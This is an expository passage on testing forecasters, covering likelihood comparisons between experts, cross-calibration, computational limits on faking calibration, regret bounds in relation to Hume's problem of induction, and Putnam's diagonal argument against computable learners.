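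3. After m such rounds, the expected value of √(Q/P) is therefore at most 0.995^m, and so is the probability that Q is as large as P.

If one expert's probabilities are correct given the inputs, an ignorant expert has at most a 1 per cent chance of coming out ahead of her after 919 rounds in which their forecasts differ by at least 10 percentage points. This holds however the inputs arise. If the two rarely differ by that much, his forecasts are nearly as good as hers, and choosing the wrong expert does little harm.

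Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why a second expert makes such a difference. Suppose that Nature tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether the chance of rain will be 90 or 10 per cent. To anyone who can't see the coin, the true probability of rain is 50 per cent, so a test that accepts the truth has to accept an ignorant expert who always says 50 per cent. An expert who sees the coin says 90 or 10 per cent, and after ten days her forecasts will typically have given the observed weather about 40 times the probability that his did. Nature's two-stage lottery reduces to a single 50 per cent chance only when the ignorant expert is judged alone.

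The likelihood test's weakness is that it always favours one expert, even if both are ignorant. In 2008 Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed cross-calibration, which checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If one expert keeps forecasting a 30 per cent chance of rain on days when the other forecasts 70, at least one of them must fail, because the frequency of rain on those days can't match both forecasts. An informed expert passes in the long run whatever the others do, while an ignorant expert tested alongside her fails for all but a topologically small set of processes. Two ignorant experts could still pass by agreeing to announce the same calibrated forecasts.

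The tester can also act as the second expert. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) gives her a prior distribution and compares the likelihood of the observed outcomes under the expert's forecasts with their likelihood under her own. Under general conditions on the prior, the test separates informed from uninformed experts with high probability under that prior. It rejects informed experts on processes where she would quickly learn the true probabilities herself. This fault seems tolerable, because she hardly needs an expert in those cases.

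### Tests that are hard to compute and tests that use the inputs

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the ignorant forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra showed that such a limit matters by finding a test that runs quickly but that no ignorant forecaster can always pass without solving very hard computational problems.

Suppose a test checks whether the first 2,000 outcomes spell out, in binary, the product of two large primes and the next 1,000 spell out the smaller prime. If they do, it rejects any forecaster whose forecasts gave the second block a combined probability of 1/1,000 or less. It rejects a forecaster who gives the true probabilities at most once in a thousand times. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the correct digits a combined probability above 1/1,000. She could then find the prime by drawing digits at random from her own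 forecasts, usually within a few thousand attempts. Nobody knows how to factor such numbers quickly on an ordinary computer, so she can't be sure of passing if she has to compute her forecasts quickly. But the test can reject her only when the outcomes contain such a problem, and there is little reason to expect one in a rainfall record.

Finer tests of how forecasts depend on the inputs are more practical. They expose a forecaster who says 50 per cent every day while wet and dry days alternate, or one who achieves coverage by switching between infinite and empty intervals. An ignorant forecaster can still pass them by using K29 with the same tests included among its features. Perdomo and Recht likewise give an algorithm for quantiles that passes such tests on arbitrary inputs, if the distribution of each outcome is smooth enough.

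An ignorant forecaster needs far more data than an informed one. With ten readings, K29's guarantee at fine resolution was uninformative until after 10^15 rounds, while an informed forecaster does well from the first evening. If there are only 1,000 kinds of evening and each recurs often, an ignorant forecaster can pass the tests by correcting her past errors for each kind. Her forecasts then follow how often it rains on each kind of evening. In the theorems, "ignorant" describes what she knew before the first round, but it would be odd to say that she has learned nothing since.

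If no kind of evening ever recurs, a forecaster has no past errors to consult. She can say 50 per cent every time, and if the outcomes look like coin tosses, a test that accepts the true probabilities must also accept her forecasts, however finely it divides the inputs. Only a comparison with an informed forecaster reveals the difference between them. Over 10,000 evenings, a forecaster who predicted each outcome correctly would have a squared loss of zero, while hers would be 2,500.

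### Regret bounds and the problem of induction

Induction is the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no argument can justify it without circularity, since its past success is a reason to trust it only for someone who already relies on it. Regret bounds hold on every sequence, so philosophers have asked whether they can answer Hume's argument.

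Perdomo and Recht think that the bounds don't bear on what a forecaster knows. They give the example of using a basketball player's success rate so far as the forecast for the next free throw. Anyone can calculate this rate whether or not the next shot has anything to do with the earlier ones, and no statistic of the past shots shows how reliable the forecast will be. They conclude that the algorithm and the inductive assumption that the future will resemble the past are "effectively independent", and that the assumption is also unrelated to any theorem about the algorithm's performance on the actual sequence. They derived their simplest defensive forecasting method, which repeats the last outcome, purely from the aim of cancelling past errors, even though a forecaster who uses it appears to assume that the weather persists.

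The philosopher Gerhard Schurz agrees that nobody can prove induction reliable, but he argues, most fully in his book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), that regret bounds justify it in another way. His argument for what he calls meta-induction has four steps:

1. A forecaster can see the forecasts of a finite number of methods. They may include scientific models, simple extrapolation and a fortune-teller. She averages them, giving each method a weight proportional to the amount by which its record so far beats her own, and no weight if it doesn't.
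2. In every possible world, her average loss eventually comes as close as one likes to that of the best of these methods, or falls below it.
3. She therefore has good reason to use this strategy before she knows anything about the world.
4. So far, inductive methods have been the most successful. Her strategy therefore tells her to favour them now.

The theorem in step 2 assumes a convex loss between 0 and 1, and its proof resembles the one for K29. The forecaster keeps a running total of her regret against each method. With N methods, the sum of the squares of the positive totals grows by at most N each round, so her regret after T rounds is at most √(NT). For 100 methods and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 1,000, compared with 152 for exponential weights.

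Step 4 relies on past success, but Schurz holds that this is no longer circular, because step 3 has already justified learning from the methods' records without assuming that the future resembles the past. His conclusion is about optimality, which means doing at least as well as one's rivals. A method can be optimal without being reliable, that is, right most of the time. If the best of 100 methods has an average absolute loss of 0.5 over 10,000 evenings, exponential weights guarantee the forecaster an average of at most about 0.515, which is close to optimal even though her forecasts are worthless.

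Tom Sterkenburg examined the argument in two articles around 2020 and concluded, with several reservations, that it comes remarkably close to justifying induction. One is that step 4 requires something like a single inductive or scientific method that has clearly done better than the alternatives. Another is that the argument justifies only staying with induction for now, since another method might take the lead tomorrow. Schurz can accept both points without giving up much, because he presents step 4 as an empirical claim about the record so far.

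Sterkenburg's more serious objection is that people keep inventing new methods, so a guarantee for a fixed, finite list doesn't show that the strategy is optimal among all the methods that will become available. Schurz replied by extending the theorem to pools that grow, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The formula for exponential weights shows why the rate matters. One can treat a new method as having copied the forecaster until it arrived, so that regret against it counts only from then on. If a pool of 100 methods doubles every 1,000 days, it contains about 100,000 methods after 10,000 days, and a forecaster who planned for that number has regret of at most about 240. If the pool doubled every day, the bound would be about 0.59 a round, which is too large to be useful.

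This reply meets the objection for any pool that people could assemble. Another problem is that long-run optimality guarantees very little about tomorrow. A forecaster could follow Schurz's strategy on most days but announce the opposite forecast on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Her total loss over 10,000 days would be at most 100 higher, and her average regret would still vanish in the long run. Bounds for a finite number of rounds limit how often she can do this, but they don't require her to trust the record on any particular day.

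### What counts as a good forecast

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what a forecast is for. Vovk distinguishes three kinds of prediction. The first is a decision, which is never true or false and is judged by its loss. The second is a statement about reality, which others can test and reject as false. The third is a frequency claim, which succeeds if it matches how often the predicted events happen.

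Schurz is concerned with how a forecaster should decide among methods. She wants to lose no more than necessary, and low regret achieves this whether or not she understands the weather. The sceptical argument concerns whether forecasts are true. If Bob could have passed Alice's test whether or not his probabilities were true, then his passing doesn't show that they are. Vovk says that a statement has content only if we know which observations would falsify it. By this standard, a forecaster whose method guarantees that she passes a particular test makes no claim that this test could refute, although a different test might still refute her forecasts.

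The sceptical argument does not weaken claims about frequency. If the forecasts matched the frequency of rain, it doesn't matter how the forecaster achieved this. Perdomo and Recht say the result lets us pretend, in retrospect, that each outcome was the toss of a coin with the announced bias. Pretending this is safe for a list of calculations chosen in advance, such as the average loss of a farmer who acts on the forecasts.

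Vovk regards statements as more fundamental than frequency claims because he derives calibration from tests of statements, and good decisions from calibration. In each case, the forecaster succeeds by guaranteeing that she passes a chosen test. The first two premises of the sceptical argument thus also make the positive results possible. A strategy that works without knowledge can be useful for making good decisions, but finding out who has knowledge requires a rival forecaster or a test that the forecaster couldn't prepare for.

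### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a logic of induction. The simplest version of his argument applies to any computable forecaster who doesn't randomise. The weather is set so that it rains exactly when her forecast is below 50 per cent. This is the adversary's rain rule again, but Putnam was concerned with how regular the resulting sequence is. Because her method is computable, so is the sequence, and a program that contains a copy of her method can predict every outcome correctly. Solomonoff induction is exempt from the argument only because no computer can carry out that method.

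The argument is consistent with theorems that hold on every sequence. K29's guarantee covers only continuous weights, under which the errors of forecasts just below and just above 50 per cent can cancel. On Putnam's sequence, K29 would fail a test that separates forecasts below 50 per cent from the rest, but the guarantee does not cover that test.

Regret bounds hold on Putnam's sequence for a different reason, which is that every expert in the pool also does badly on it. Suppose the forecaster combines 100 experts by exponential weights, with absolute loss. Over 10,000 rounds of Putnam's sequence, her total loss is at least 5,000. Her regret is at most 152, so every expert must have lost at least 4,848. The rule that predicts the sequence perfectly therefore can't be among them. If she adds it to the pool, her forecasts change, and Putnam's construction produces a new sequence that the added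 rule no longer fits. Putnam's rule itself can't join the pool as one of Vovk's experts who respond to her current forecast, because their advice must vary continuously with that forecast and his rule jumps at 50 per cent.

The benchmark class can still be very large, such as the set of all programs of at most 20 bits, which has about two million members. If the forecaster gives each program a fixed time limit and combines all their answers, her regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 270. She has to run every program to produce a forecast, so a program that simulates her would exceed either the time limit or 20 bits.

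A computable forecaster can't extend her benchmark class to every computable rule. Suppose a program could list exactly the computable rules that always give an answer. The Bayesian mixture of those rules would be computable, so Putnam's recipe would produce a computable sequence on which a forecaster using the mixture loses at least ln 2 every day. Her total log-loss would eventually pass any fixed limit. But the rule that predicts this sequence would be on the list, so by the mixture bound her total could never exceed ln(1/w), where w is that rule's prior weight. This contradiction shows that no such program exists. Every computable forecaster therefore has to leave some computable patterns out of her benchmark class, without knowing whether the weather follows one of them.
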